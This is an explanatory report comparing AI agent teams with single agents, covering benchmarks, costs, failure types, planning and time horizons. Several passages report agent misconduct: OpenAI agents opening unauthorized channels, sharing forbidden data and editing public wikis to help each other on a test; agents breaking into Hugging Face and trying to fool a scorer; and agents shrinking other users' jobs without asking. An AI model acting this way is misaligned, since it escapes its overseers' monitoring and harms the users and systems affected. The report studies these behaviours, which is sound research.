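Nobody told these agents to work together, but OpenAI had trained the research model to collaborate with other agents. In training, its models could use an official tool to start helper agents and exchange messages with them. OpenAI found that agents had occasionally improvised other channels when this tool was unavailable, and that training had reinforced the habit. In one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed fairly constant, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, increased sharply.

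Later experiments suggest that small changes in an agent's instructions can also have a large effect. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), an attempt to reproduce the incident, added a line telling agents they had been trained to collaborate, after which the agents asked others for help much more often. The study calls this crude evidence about training, since telling a model it has been trained is not the same as training it. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), listing a shared message board in one line of a configuration file was enough for agents to start coordinating on it.

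*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) gave agents interdependent tasks and a shared place to store notes, without telling them that other agents existed. Whether they used each other's results depended on the model. One model's agents coordinated in 50 of 50 test worlds when instructed to check the workspace again before submitting, but in only 1 of 50 without that instruction. The lack of such an instruction may also help explain the silence on Moltbook, where for weeks the checklist had no step for checking replies.

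These experiments cover how agents start using a shared channel, but not whether the same agents would go on to appoint successors, divide up a project and work on it for days. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) treats the incident as evidence that agents can do sustained, coordinated work by themselves, and describes an experiment that gave a swarm a research problem.

*OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) describes another case, in which OpenAI agents assigned a test of web research discovered that they could edit public wikis. They spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages there to help one another with the test.

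## Teams compared with a single agent on the same work

The group that attacked Hugging Face had hundreds of members, so it could make far more attempts at each problem than one agent. Extra attempts alone can make a team succeed. An agent that solves a problem one time in five has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. Ten such agents would look like a strong team even if they never communicated, provided there was a way to identify the right answer.

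Teams also use more tokens. In 2025, Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* reported that a team with Claude Opus 4 as its lead and Claude Sonnet 4 helpers outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal research test. But teams typically used nearly four times as many tokens as single agents (about 15 times as many as an ordinary chat, compared with about four). On BrowseComp, which tests whether agents can find obscure facts on the web, token use explained 80% of the variance in performance. Anthropic concluded that teams work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem."

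A single agent can't always make good use of a bigger budget, however. Anthropic asked a team and a single agent to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided the search among its helpers and found the answer, while the single agent searched for one thing at a time and failed. More tokens might not have helped it, since its context window would have kept filling up. Testing this would require giving a single agent the team's budget.

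### What makes a comparison fair

A fair single-agent baseline has the same model, tools, budget, tasks and scoring as the team. The budget is the hardest part to match. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* (2026) matches the number of steps. On one benchmark, the single agent gets 50 steps and the team gets 25 in each of two phases. But one step can use many more tokens than another.

*MAC-Bench* (2026) instead limits tokens to 5, 10 or 15 million per task, depending on the workload, and counts both what the model reads and what it writes. If several helpers read the same instructions, each reading counts toward the team's limit. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) counts only the tokens that the model writes, so the repeated reading is left out. The same team, working the same way, could pass one of these tests and fail the other.

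The second study also has a useful control, in which one agent follows the team's cycle of planning and reviewing by itself. A team may do well because this cycle makes it check its work. If the single agent does as well as the team, the extra agents did not improve the results.

### Fifty web apps

Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) measured cost and time on 50 web applications, which GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 had to build from written specifications. Each model worked alone and as a team, at medium and maximum reasoning effort. A team's lead agent could have up to five helpers at once and was told to split the work into independent parts, delegate them, then integrate and verify the result. Other agents then tested each finished app by clicking through it. The score is the average share of these tests that an app passed.

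| Model and effort | Score, alone → team | Cost per app, alone → team | Median minutes, alone → team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol, medium | 77.6% → 84.9% | $1.22 → $3.07 | 12.4 → 11.9 |
| Sol, maximum | 89.0% → 90.4% | $4.82 → $8.54 | 38.4 → 27.6 |
| Opus, medium | 91.5% → 91.2% | $4.08 → $9.10 | 20.3 → 26.6 |
| Opus, maximum | 89.8% → 93.2% | $23.77 → $122 | 74.7 → 174.1 |

Teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents. Only Sol's medium-effort team scored significantly higher than the single agent, by 7.3 points (*p* = 0.005, which would remain significant after correcting for four comparisons). That setup also had the most room to improve. Fifty apps are too few to rule out moderate gains in the other setups. For Opus at maximum effort, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 8.3.

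Even Sol's gain may not show that teamwork was the best use of the money. A single Sol agent at maximum effort scored 89.0%, more than the medium-effort team, though it cost 1.6 times as much and took three times as long. Vals AI did not test effort levels between the single agent's two settings, but if its score rose in a straight line with cost, it would reach about 83.5% at the team's $3.07, close to the team's 84.9%. Changing the model was also better value than adding helpers, since one Opus agent at medium effort outscored every Sol setup and cost less than half as much as Sol's most expensive team.

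Most of the extra money was spent on rereading context. Each helper has its own context, which contains the specification and its work so far, and the harness resends it to the model at every call. At maximum effort, Opus's helpers read a median of 224 million stored tokens per app, compared with 17 million for their lead and 55 million for an agent working alone.

Sol's lead gave parts of the app to parallel helpers within minutes and tested the result itself. Opus's lead usually began by writing a specification for how the parts would fit together, then sent in builders and testers in waves. Agreeing on the boundaries first is a sensible way to handle dependencies, but each wave has to wait for the one before it. Opus's teams were slower than its single agents at both effort levels.

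### Six ways to organize a team

Vals AI tested one way of organizing a team, while *Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested six published designs in a common framework, BenchAgent. All six used GPT-4.1, an older model, on 3,302 problems from ten benchmarks in mathematics, reading, reasoning, coding and following instructions. The researchers ran everything three times.

| Setup | Average accuracy | Tokens per problem |
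|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 76.7% | 23,713 |
| EvoAgent | 79.7% | 30,037 |
| ChatEval | 74.9% | 103,023 |
| LLM-Debate | 74.7% | 32,987 |
| Jarvis | 69.3% | 8,654 |
| CAMEL | 68.6% | 7,725 |
| AutoGen | 67.9% | 11,635 |

Only EvoAgent, which repeatedly revises its agents' prompts, beat the single agent on average, and it did so in all three runs. Nearly two thirds of its net gain came from one reasoning benchmark, BBH. Without BBH, its lead would have been about 1.2 points instead of 3.

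The comparison gave the teams and the single agent the same tools and the same step limits for each run of the basic agent, but a team could run that agent as often as its design required. ChatEval used more than four times as many tokens as the single agent and still did worse. Jarvis, CAMEL and AutoGen used at most half as many tokens as the single agent, so their low scores don't show how well they would have done with as many.

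Results also varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. LLM-Debate, in which agents argue over proposed answers, scored 94.7% on the coding test HumanEval, almost ten points above the single agent, but 27.8% on AIME competition math problems, where the single agent scored 48.9%. ChatEval beat the single agent by 22 points at following instructions but solved 4.4% of the AIME problems.

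ChatEval struggled partly because it lost correct answers. In one run, Fu and colleagues could compare its first and last answers on 371 grade-school math problems. It went from right to wrong on 36 of them and from wrong to right on six. Extra agents can catch mistakes, but they can also talk each other out of a correct answer or drop it while combining their replies.

The results changed again on GAIA, whose 165 tasks involve searching, reading files and using tools. Jarvis scored 46.7% and the single agent 37.6%, while EvoAgent did slightly worse than the single agent. With another model, Qwen3-32B, all six teams did worse than one agent. A team design that helps one model on one kind of task may therefore hurt performance with a different model or task, although each result comes from a single run.

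The best result on GAIA came from a workflow in Claude Code, again running GPT-4.1, that created agents and assigned their roles as it ran. It solved 66.7% of the tasks with about a ninth of the single agent's tokens. But the single agent ran in different software with different limits. Fu and colleagues did not test a single agent in Claude Code, so the score may be due more to Claude Code than to the use of a team.

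In Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026), Diane Sarkis writes that, among Anthropic's customers, a single agent that could load extra instructions and tools when needed often produced better work than a set of specialist agents, and often cost less and responded faster. Some companies had given every department its own agent, so their software mirrored their organization chart.

### What goes wrong inside a team

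The best-known attempt to explain such losses is a list of failures from the University of California, Berkeley. For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), researchers studied 150 records of teams at work and identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups:

- **Design of the system:** for example, an agent disobeys the task or its role, or repeats steps.
- **Misalignment between agents:** for example, an agent withholds information, ignores another's input or drifts away from the task.
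- **Verification:** for example, a team stops too early, or checks its result badly or not at all.

The researchers extended this to a dataset of more than 1,600 records from seven frameworks. The models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, are long outdated, but agents in AI Village failed in similar ways when they ignored Gemini's pictures and announced success too early.

Single agents also disobey instructions and stop too early, so a list of what goes wrong in teams can't show that teams do worse. The failures that matter most may not be specific to teams. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the list to runs with newer models and found that incorrect verification best distinguished failed runs from successful ones. With Gemini 3 Flash, it occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones.

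A team can still make poor checking worse, because each agent may assume that another has already checked the work. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of agents that had to estimate a probability. The later agents did not check whether the evidence they received was substantive, and the chain produced a confident estimate.

### When every user has a separate agent

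In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that serve different users but draw on the same resource. They wrote 77 scenarios in four settings. In each scenario, they compared one agent that served every user with a team in which each user had an agent and the agents could message one another. They are releasing 74 of the scenarios, from three of the settings, as a benchmark called MAMUBench.

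The goal here is only partly shared. Each agent works for its own user, and the users can't all get what they want, though they would all benefit from a good compromise. Teams reached worse results in every setting. These are the figures for Claude Opus 5:

| Shared resource | Measure | Team | One agent for everyone | What helped the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 30% | 64% | A lead agent told to rank jobs by value |
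| Queue for merging code | Value of merged changes, as a share of the best possible | 81% | 92% | A stated order of priority |
| Clinic calendar, with facts spread over several calls | Urgent and displaced patients both booked | 70% | 85% | Strict rules for booking |
| Group order or booking | One user's special request honored | About half as often as one agent | — | No checkout before reading messages |

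In the first setting, 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight budget for computing jobs. In one scenario, their 92 jobs need 288 million tokens but the budget is 100 million, so someone has to decide which jobs to drop. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 66% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 5.

Every version of a lead agent improved these results. With four or eight users, teams whose lead was told to rank jobs by value even beat the single agent. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) found a similar problem in teams that did have a common task, such as building software to triage patients with sepsis. Their members were less likely than a single agent to check whether the whole system was safe, and more likely to deflect responsibility when it wasn't. Making one member responsible for safety reliably helped, but having members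 criticize each other's work did not.

Some agents did the opposite and stopped or shrank other users' jobs without asking. GPT and Qwen agents did this about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, which shows a limitation of the score. It measures value to the whole group, which no user had asked for, and an agent that protects its own user's less important job is arguably doing what it was told.

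In the merge queue, four agents each had a change to merge into a program before a deadline, and there wasn't enough time to test every change. The Opus team did about as well with a stated order of priority as with a lead who enforced one. Its problem had been a lack of agreement about which changes mattered most.

The clinic team had a different problem. The calendar was full, so agents had to move a routine appointment to book an urgent patient. In 80% of the cases where an Opus team failed to book a patient whose story had come in over several calls, at least one agent knew all the urgent facts by the end. The agents often offered a later day instead of moving an appointment. Instructions that ruled this out, and told agents to act on what they heard from other callers, raised the team's success across all 24 scenarios from 70.5% to 95.3%. The single agent scored 84.3% without these instructions,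 so its score can't be fairly compared with the team's 95.3%.

Opus teams also succeeded more often when they couldn't send messages (81.0%) than in matched runs when they could (69.5%). Teams without messaging could still read shared notes about the patients.

### A group order, step by step

The group orders show how a team can fail even though an agent sends the right message to the right place. A common failure goes like this:

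1. Several users ask their agents to put together one food order with a spending limit. One user wants only a side dish.
2. That user's agent sends this request to the agent that will place the order.
3. The harness delivers the request like a new message from a user, so the second agent can carry on before the message enters its context.
4. The second agent checks out. The order is now final, and the request arrives too late.

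Across four models, the request had been sent to the agent placing the order in 94% to 99% of completed runs, but it was in that agent's context at checkout in only 47% to 67%. Agents honored the request 56% to 68% of the time when it was in their context and 19% to 36% of the time when it wasn't. When the request had not yet reached the agent's context, someone applying the Berkeley list might still record that the agent ignored another agent's input.

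Paliskara and colleagues then reran the failed orders. With Opus, 45.5% succeeded on a plain retry, which is the baseline for judging any fix. Letting only a lead check out was hardly better, at 47.4%, but 73.1% succeeded when a program blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. Appointing a lead had worked well for the token budget, where the team lacked a decision, but it could not make messages arrive in time.

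The teams lost even though they had plenty of tokens. Running Opus once on MAMUBench in every setup takes about 5.4 billion tokens, and the teams with messages use 3.4 billion of them. People may still be unable to replace their separate agents with one that serves everyone, since that agent would need access to all their calendars, budgets and private requests.

### Which tasks repay a team

A team is most likely to be worthwhile when the work splits into large parts that agents can do in parallel. Anthropic recommends helpers for parallel tasks whose contexts the lead can discard afterward, for work that overloads one agent's context, and for agents that struggle with too many tools or conflicting instructions. The search for the board members fits the first two descriptions, and Anthropic's search for security flaws fits the first. In both, the lead or the group can use an agent's finding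 without knowing how that agent got it. Anthropic also says that current agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other like tools, with a clear request and a clear answer, but have trouble dealing with long-lived peers.

The time a team saves can also justify its extra cost. At maximum effort, Sol's team finished an app almost 11 minutes sooner than a single agent for an extra $3.72, which is cheap if a person is waiting. At medium effort, an extra $1.85 saved half a minute.

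When the parts of a task depend closely on each other, the first thing to try is usually more reasoning effort or a better model, as the web apps suggest. In one exception, *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 tasks to simulated consultancies and software teams, whose agents had different roles and a common goal. The groups found more effective but less ethical solutions than single agents did.

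None of these comparisons involves a project lasting days. The slowest setup in Vals AI's test took a median of just under three hours per app. Some projects, such as the first Fermat proof, are too large for one agent to finish in days. For projects of that size, it is more important to know why some teams finish and others don't than whether a team beats one agent.

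## Why some groups succeed, and how much planning explains

The five questions from the first section make it possible to compare groups that otherwise have little in common:

| Group | Who set the goal? | Who made the plan? | How did agents share project state? | How did anyone check success? | What did the group achieve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moltbook | Nobody | Nobody | They didn't; the feed buried most posts | Nobody did | Millions of posts, almost no joint work |
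| AI Village, 2025 | Staff | The agents, with some rescues by staff | Group chat and separate memory files | Mostly the agents' own reports | About $2,000 for charity and an event for 23 people |
| AgentWorld, best model | The designers | The agents | Chat | A program | 52% of tasks |
| Anthropic's fantasy games | Anthropic | The agents | Forum and code repository | No clear test of a good game | Bad games |
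| C compiler | Carlini | Mostly the agents, one task at a time | Claims and notes in the repository | Test suites and GCC | A compiler that could build Linux |
| Fermat, first run | Anthropic | The agents, following a published proof | Prove2Me's graph | Lean | A complete proof in 11 days |
| Fermat, second run | Anthropic | Anthropic listed 59 milestones, and the agents planned the rest | Database and repository | Lean | A complete proof in 28.7 hours |
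| Hugging Face attack | The agents | The agents | Message board | The scorer gave no feedback | A break-in, but no way to trick the scorer |

Agents worked for days both on goals people gave them and on one they formed themselves, so the source of the goal doesn't seem to decide the outcome. Having a lead agent doesn't seem to either, since the compiler team had none and the second Fermat team had one. The compiler team and both Fermat teams were the only groups in the table with both a reliable record of who was doing what and a program that rejected faulty work during the project.

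These features may not have caused the success, because the successful projects also had other advantages. Compilers and formal proofs have exact targets, and textbooks and published proofs explain how to reach them. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, observes that the best-known demonstrations of large agent teams, including the C compiler, share "a simple, verifiable success criterion" that most real software lacks.

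### The arithmetic of long chains

If 1,000 agents each write one post, and each post has a 50% chance of being acceptable, they will produce about 500 acceptable posts. Twice as many agents will produce about twice as many, and each failure means only one fewer acceptable post.

A project is much more likely to fail when every step is necessary. If each of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*, the whole project succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. With 100 steps and a 99% chance of success at each, the project has about a 37% chance of success. Adding agents doesn't help if each step still gets only one attempt.

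Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this formula around to find how long a chain can get before its chance of success falls to *s*:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing a project of about 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing about 693 steps, so a small improvement in accuracy per step lets it finish projects ten times as long.

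A checker can produce a similar gain without a better model. Suppose it catches 90% of errors and lets the agent try again once. A step now succeeds if the first attempt is right, or if it is wrong, the checker notices and the second attempt is right:

$$0.99 + 0.01 \times 0.9 \times 0.99 = 0.99891$$

The chance of completing all 100 steps rises from 37% to 0.99891¹⁰⁰, or about 90%.

Very large projects need even better checking. If each of the 29,511 theorems behind the first Fermat proof had a 99.99% chance of being right and nobody checked them, the chance that all were right would be only about 5%. Because Lean rejected faulty proofs, a mistake delayed the agents but did not invalidate the result.

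A good checker also makes extra agents useful on a chain of steps. An agent that gets each step right half the time has essentially no chance of completing 100 steps. But if ten agents attempt each step and a perfect checker finds a correct attempt whenever there is one, a step fails only when all ten agents get it wrong, which happens once in 1,024 times. The group then has a 91% chance of completing all 100 steps.

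Without a good checker, this advantage disappears. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on how agents fail, cites a study of ten leading agents in which more attempts did not reliably help, partly because the agents couldn't tell which ones had worked.

These calculations assume that attempts are independent and that every step is equally hard, but neither is quite true. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so ten copies may do little better than one on a step the model misunderstands. When Anthropic had agents play repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, where each player can cooperate with or betray the other, they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same time, even though they could communicate.

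*LEAD* (2026), a study of long reasoning tasks, found that errors also cluster on a few hard steps. Suppose 99 of the 100 steps never fail and the other succeeds 37% of the time. The project's overall chance of success is still 37%, but the same checker with one retry now raises it to only about 57%, instead of 90%. Unlimited retries would raise it to about 85%, as long as the agent doesn't keep failing for the same reason. It might be better to split the hard step into easier ones, as agents could do on Prove2Me when a statement was too hard to prove.

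### Who has to talk to whom

The number of possible connections grows quickly in a group of equals, where *n* agents form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. If all the others talk only to a lead agent, there are *n* − 1 links.

| Agents | Links among peers | Links with one lead |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 3 |
| 16 | 120 | 15 |
| 80 | 3,160 | 79 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 999 |

Real groups use only a small share of the possible links. The roughly 1,200 agents on the message board before and during the Hugging Face attack could form about 719,000 pairs. Even if each of the 24,778 directed messages that Wijk and colleagues counted had connected a different pair, they would have covered only 3.4% of the pairs. A shared board lets an agent reach all the others through one link, but the agent then has to find what matters among everyone else's messages.

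A group with a lead agent needs fewer communication links, but the lead has to handle all of them. If the lead in the second Fermat run had dealt with one helper at a time, it would have had less than two minutes for each over the entire 28.7 hours. The shared database probably carried much of the communication that the lead had no time for. Martin says Anthropic chose this kind of database partly because Claude already knew how to use it.

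A single agent has no links with other agents to manage, which helps explain why it is often hard to beat. Chen and colleagues mention that a single coding agent formalized point-set topology, a branch of mathematics, in roughly 130,000 lines of Lean. The textbook project wrote about as many lines in 30,000 agent runs, although the two subjects may not be equally difficult.

### Planning for agents that see different things

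Planning for several agents can also be harder in a strict mathematical sense. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013; first published in 2000) studies a planner that writes instructions for agents before they act. The planner is given every possible state of the world, how likely each action is to lead to each state, and the reward each action earns. It must decide whether any set of instructions can earn a given average reward within a fixed number of steps.

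The difficulty depends on what the agents can see while they act:

| Who acts | Complexity | What this means |
|---|---|---|
| One agent that sees everything | P-complete | A computer can solve it in polynomial time, meaning time that grows like a fixed power of the problem's size |
| One agent with a partial view | PSPACE-complete | There is probably no polynomial-time method |
| Two or more agents with different partial views | NEXP-complete | There is certainly no polynomial-time method, and the worst cases probably take doubly exponential time |

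Doubly exponential time grows like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, which is about 4.3 billion when *n* is 5. For three or more agents, the problem stays NEXP-complete even if their combined views would reveal everything, because no agent can act on what only the others see.

The proof uses a puzzle that shows where the difficulty comes from. Two agents in separate rooms each see the position of one square in a large grid and must name a tile for it. They must name the same tile if they have the same square, and tiles that satisfy a set of matching rules if their squares are neighbors. Neither agent knows which square the other has, so they can be sure of winning only if they agreed in advance on a valid tiling of the whole grid. In a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 squares, 40 coin flips are enough to pick both positions, but the plan has to cover more than a million squares. If the agents could compare positions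 before answering, they would have to agree on only two tiles.

This result concerns finding an exact answer in the worst case, so it doesn't show that ordinary projects are this hard or that a good enough plan is hard to find. Teams of people face the same theorem and still complete joint projects. Language-model agents can also send messages and revise their plans, whereas the agents in the puzzle can't communicate. If all agents always had the same information, one planner could treat them as a single agent. The result is therefore a better argument for sharing information than for expecting groups to fail. It also suggests that a very capable lead agent is not enough if its helpers have to act on information that only they have.

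### The case that planning is the bottleneck

One explanation for the failures of agent groups is that the agents plan badly, either at the start or when something goes wrong.

Agents used to be poor planners, even when working alone. In a 2024 test that Albayaydh and colleagues describe, GPT-4 had to plan multi-day trips that met many requirements at once. It often met individual requirements, but only 0.6% of its plans met all of them. Stronger reasoning models reached about 10%, and adding outside programs that checked the plans raised the best result to about 65%. These models are long outdated.

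The Fermat project, the most impressive evidence from a group, succeeded only once the agents had a graph of what remained to be proved. The approach also works for small groups. Anthropic reports that agents on three consumer subscriptions used Prove2Me to formalize Vinogradov's three primes theorem in three days. The theorem states that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

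But besides serving as a plan, the graph made up for the agents' failing memory, according to Anthropic, which also credits the platform with faster compilation and with descriptions that let agents find and reuse one another's theorems. The agents wrote most of the graph themselves and kept changing it. In Anthropic's record of the run, the number of proved theorems in the final theorem's dependency tree dips on the seventh day because the tree was being rewired, not because the agents lost work. So the agents could evidently make and revise a plan once they had somewhere to keep it.

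*SyncPlan* offers cleaner evidence that better plans help, from another test of its central planner, on Honor of Kings, a game between teams of five. With an untrained Gemini 3.5 Flash as the planner, the system completed 72.1% of its tasks, compared with 68.7% for the best earlier method. That difference is within the margin of error. A planner trained on expert games and then rewarded for plans that worked completed 86.3%. Programs carried out the plans in both cases, so the gain did not require agents to get better at executing them. But training also penalized formatting errors in plans, so part of the gain may come from producing more plans that the programs could run.

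AgentWorld's results point the same way, though less clearly. Averaged across the four main models, teams completed only 12% of "coordination" tasks and 20% of "construction" tasks, while the rates for survival tasks ranged from 67% to 100%. But those first two categories were the rarest, so their averages rest on few tasks. Shu and colleagues name the inability to maintain a shared plan as one of three recurring failures, along with poor communication and confusion about roles, but forgetting a plan is a different problem from being unable to make one.

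### Agents that fail with the plan in front of them

Sinha and colleagues tested whether models could carry out a plan someone else had made, using a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On each turn, they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

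Nearly all the models got the first step right. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. Its accuracy also fell from turn to turn. To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with a mixture of right and wrong ones. The more errors a model's history contained, the more errors it made next. This effect persisted in larger models, but not in versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering.

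Reasoning also let models complete far more steps at once. When given many words in a single turn, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 of them with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4. If the chance of an error were the same at every step, the models' per-step accuracies would be about 99.99% and 99.95%. Both models are now old, but the comparison shows how a tiny difference in reliability can look like a large difference in planning ability.

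This test covered only single agents doing arithmetic, and Sinha and colleagues point out that real tasks can have several correct plans and steps of very different difficulty. It still shows that failure on a long task doesn't prove the plan was bad. *LEAD* similarly found that models failed on long puzzles even when given the strategy for solving them, and that reliable execution required splitting the task into parts. Planning and execution are therefore hard to separate completely, because a good plan divides the work into steps the agents can carry out.

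Groups may have an advantage here because they can hand work to an agent that has not seen the earlier mistakes. This is similar to removing the earlier history, which reduced the harm from past errors in Sinha and colleagues' tests of models that did not reason first. Carlini's agents started every session with no memory of the last, though they read one another's notes.

Agents can also lose track of the goal. Albayaydh and colleagues cite a 2025 study of web agents that succeeded on 40% to 50% of short tasks but on less than 10% when the same tasks came within a longer history of interactions. The relevant information was still in the agents' context, but they mostly forgot the original goal and got stuck in loops.

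### What a better plan would have fixed

Anthropic's game project seems to be only weak evidence against the planning thesis. Appointing a chief executive made little difference, but the chief executive had few means of directing anyone, and Anthropic did not measure the quality of the plans. The hidden-profile tests, in which each agent held a private fact, are stronger evidence. Most models' groups failed because the agents didn't tell each other what they knew, even though the tests required no division of labor and no long sequence of steps. In AgentWorld, a written plan did not make up for the lack of chat.

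The failures in earlier sections also have a variety of causes:

| What went wrong | Main problem | Would a better plan have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Village's agents recruited people for an experiment before building the versions to compare | Planning | Yes |
| Sixteen agents all fixed the same compiler bug | Planning | Yes, by dividing the work |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro spent most of two weeks clicking in the wrong place | Execution | No |
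| The early Fermat attempts lost track of what was done | Project state | Only with a reliable place to record it |
| An agent placed a group order before reading a request | Communication | Yes, if it included waiting for messages |
| Four agents searched for a mailing list that o3 had invented | Checking | No |
| Agents built on a wrong definition from a textbook | Checking | Partly, since nobody took on the repair |
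| The Hugging Face agents tried to fool a scorer that was not looking | Checking | No |

Only the first two cases are clearly failures of planning. The cases were memorable rather than representative, and some of the labels are debatable. If planning included every decision about when to send a message or check a result, nearly every failure would be a planning failure. That diagnosis wouldn't help anyone decide what to fix, because it would be the same for a team that needs a better test as for one that needs a better schedule.

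Planning probably matters most when it makes agents less dependent on one another. In its 2025 account of its research system, Anthropic said that work with many dependencies between agents was a poor fit for teams. The Fermat proofs have thousands of dependencies, but agents can work on both sides of a dependency at once because the statements are worded exactly. Most projects don't come with such statements, so someone has to write them. Claude Opus 5.5's lead agents usually wrote something similar for Vals AI's web apps, but at medium effort their teams still scored no better than a single agent.

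## What more capable models change

Many group failures began when a single agent clicked in the wrong place, forgot a picture or invented a mailing list. Better models should make such mistakes less often. It is less clear whether they will also share what they know with each other or take on work that no one has been assigned.

### How long a task can one agent finish?

METR, which employs two of the three Hugging Face investigators, measures the ability of single agents in "time horizons". Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that skilled people first work through most of over a hundred tasks, mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time people needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which that chance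 is one half. It measures task difficulty rather than how long the agent runs, since agents usually finish several times faster than people.

GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long and often had to guess how long people would take to do them.

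In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The next month, METR (2026) tried Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's ability. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The model sometimes misread nuanced instructions, and it picked poor measures of success on an open-ended research task.

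The pace of improvement is better established than any single model's time horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data in several ways, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But if the estimates of how long the tasks take humans are off by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Opus 4.6's horizon could then be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

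The same proportional increase in time horizon can be harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks of two minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of task length, so the recent doublings in time horizon seem comparable.

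In November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added much longer tasks and some that no program can score, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. One task was to design a new test of AI models. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, but they rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) had six models do real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

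A lead agent needs judgment to decide which parts of a project are worth doing. Models seem to be improving fastest at work that a program can check, where groups of agents already do best.

### What a longer horizon does for a group

An agent with a longer horizon can take on a larger part of a project, which leaves fewer boundaries between parts. Suppose a project would take one person 960 hours. If agents divide it into four-hour parts, they have 240 parts and 28,680 pairs of parts that could conflict. Using 12-hour parts reduces this to 80 parts and 3,160 pairs.

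A 50% chance of success is far too low for a part that other agents rely on, however. If an agent with horizon *H* ran the same risk of failure at every moment, its chance of finishing a task of length *t* would be

$$P(t) = 0.5^{\,t/H}$$

If an agent fails at a constant rate and has a 50% chance of completing a 12-hour task, its chance of success reaches 99% only for tasks of about ten minutes or less. Real failures are less regular, and METR does not report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks. Still, an agent that often completes a 12-hour task may need someone to check its work many times along the way.

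Extra copies of an agent can't always replace a longer horizon, because they tend to fail at the same tasks. Of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third and always failed another third. Ten copies of GPT-5 could therefore solve at most about two thirds of them, even with a perfect checker. A better model may solve some of the tasks that every copy of the old one failed.

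METR deliberately doesn't count the work that is easiest for groups as a long task. It treats a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could divide them up. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. That knowledge is hard to pass on, and METR's tests don't measure whether an agent would share it with another. In Anthropic's hidden-profile tests, most models that succeeded alone failed in groups.

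### Does coordination come with general ability?

The evidence that more capable models coordinate better comes mainly from comparisons between generations of Claude. The newer models merged most of their work on the fantasy games, and Mythos 5's groups were much better than the others at sharing private facts. Anthropic found that performance on those tests rose with the model's intelligence. Newer models were also better at seeing through the scout's lies, and the models ranked in the same order across four scenarios. When three agents had incompatible tasks, most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours, while Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 left dozens of conflicts unresolved.

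These gains make sense because an agent that works with others has to reason about what they know and how they will react. Anthropic suspects that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 kept escalating because they repeatedly failed to consider the other agents' goals.

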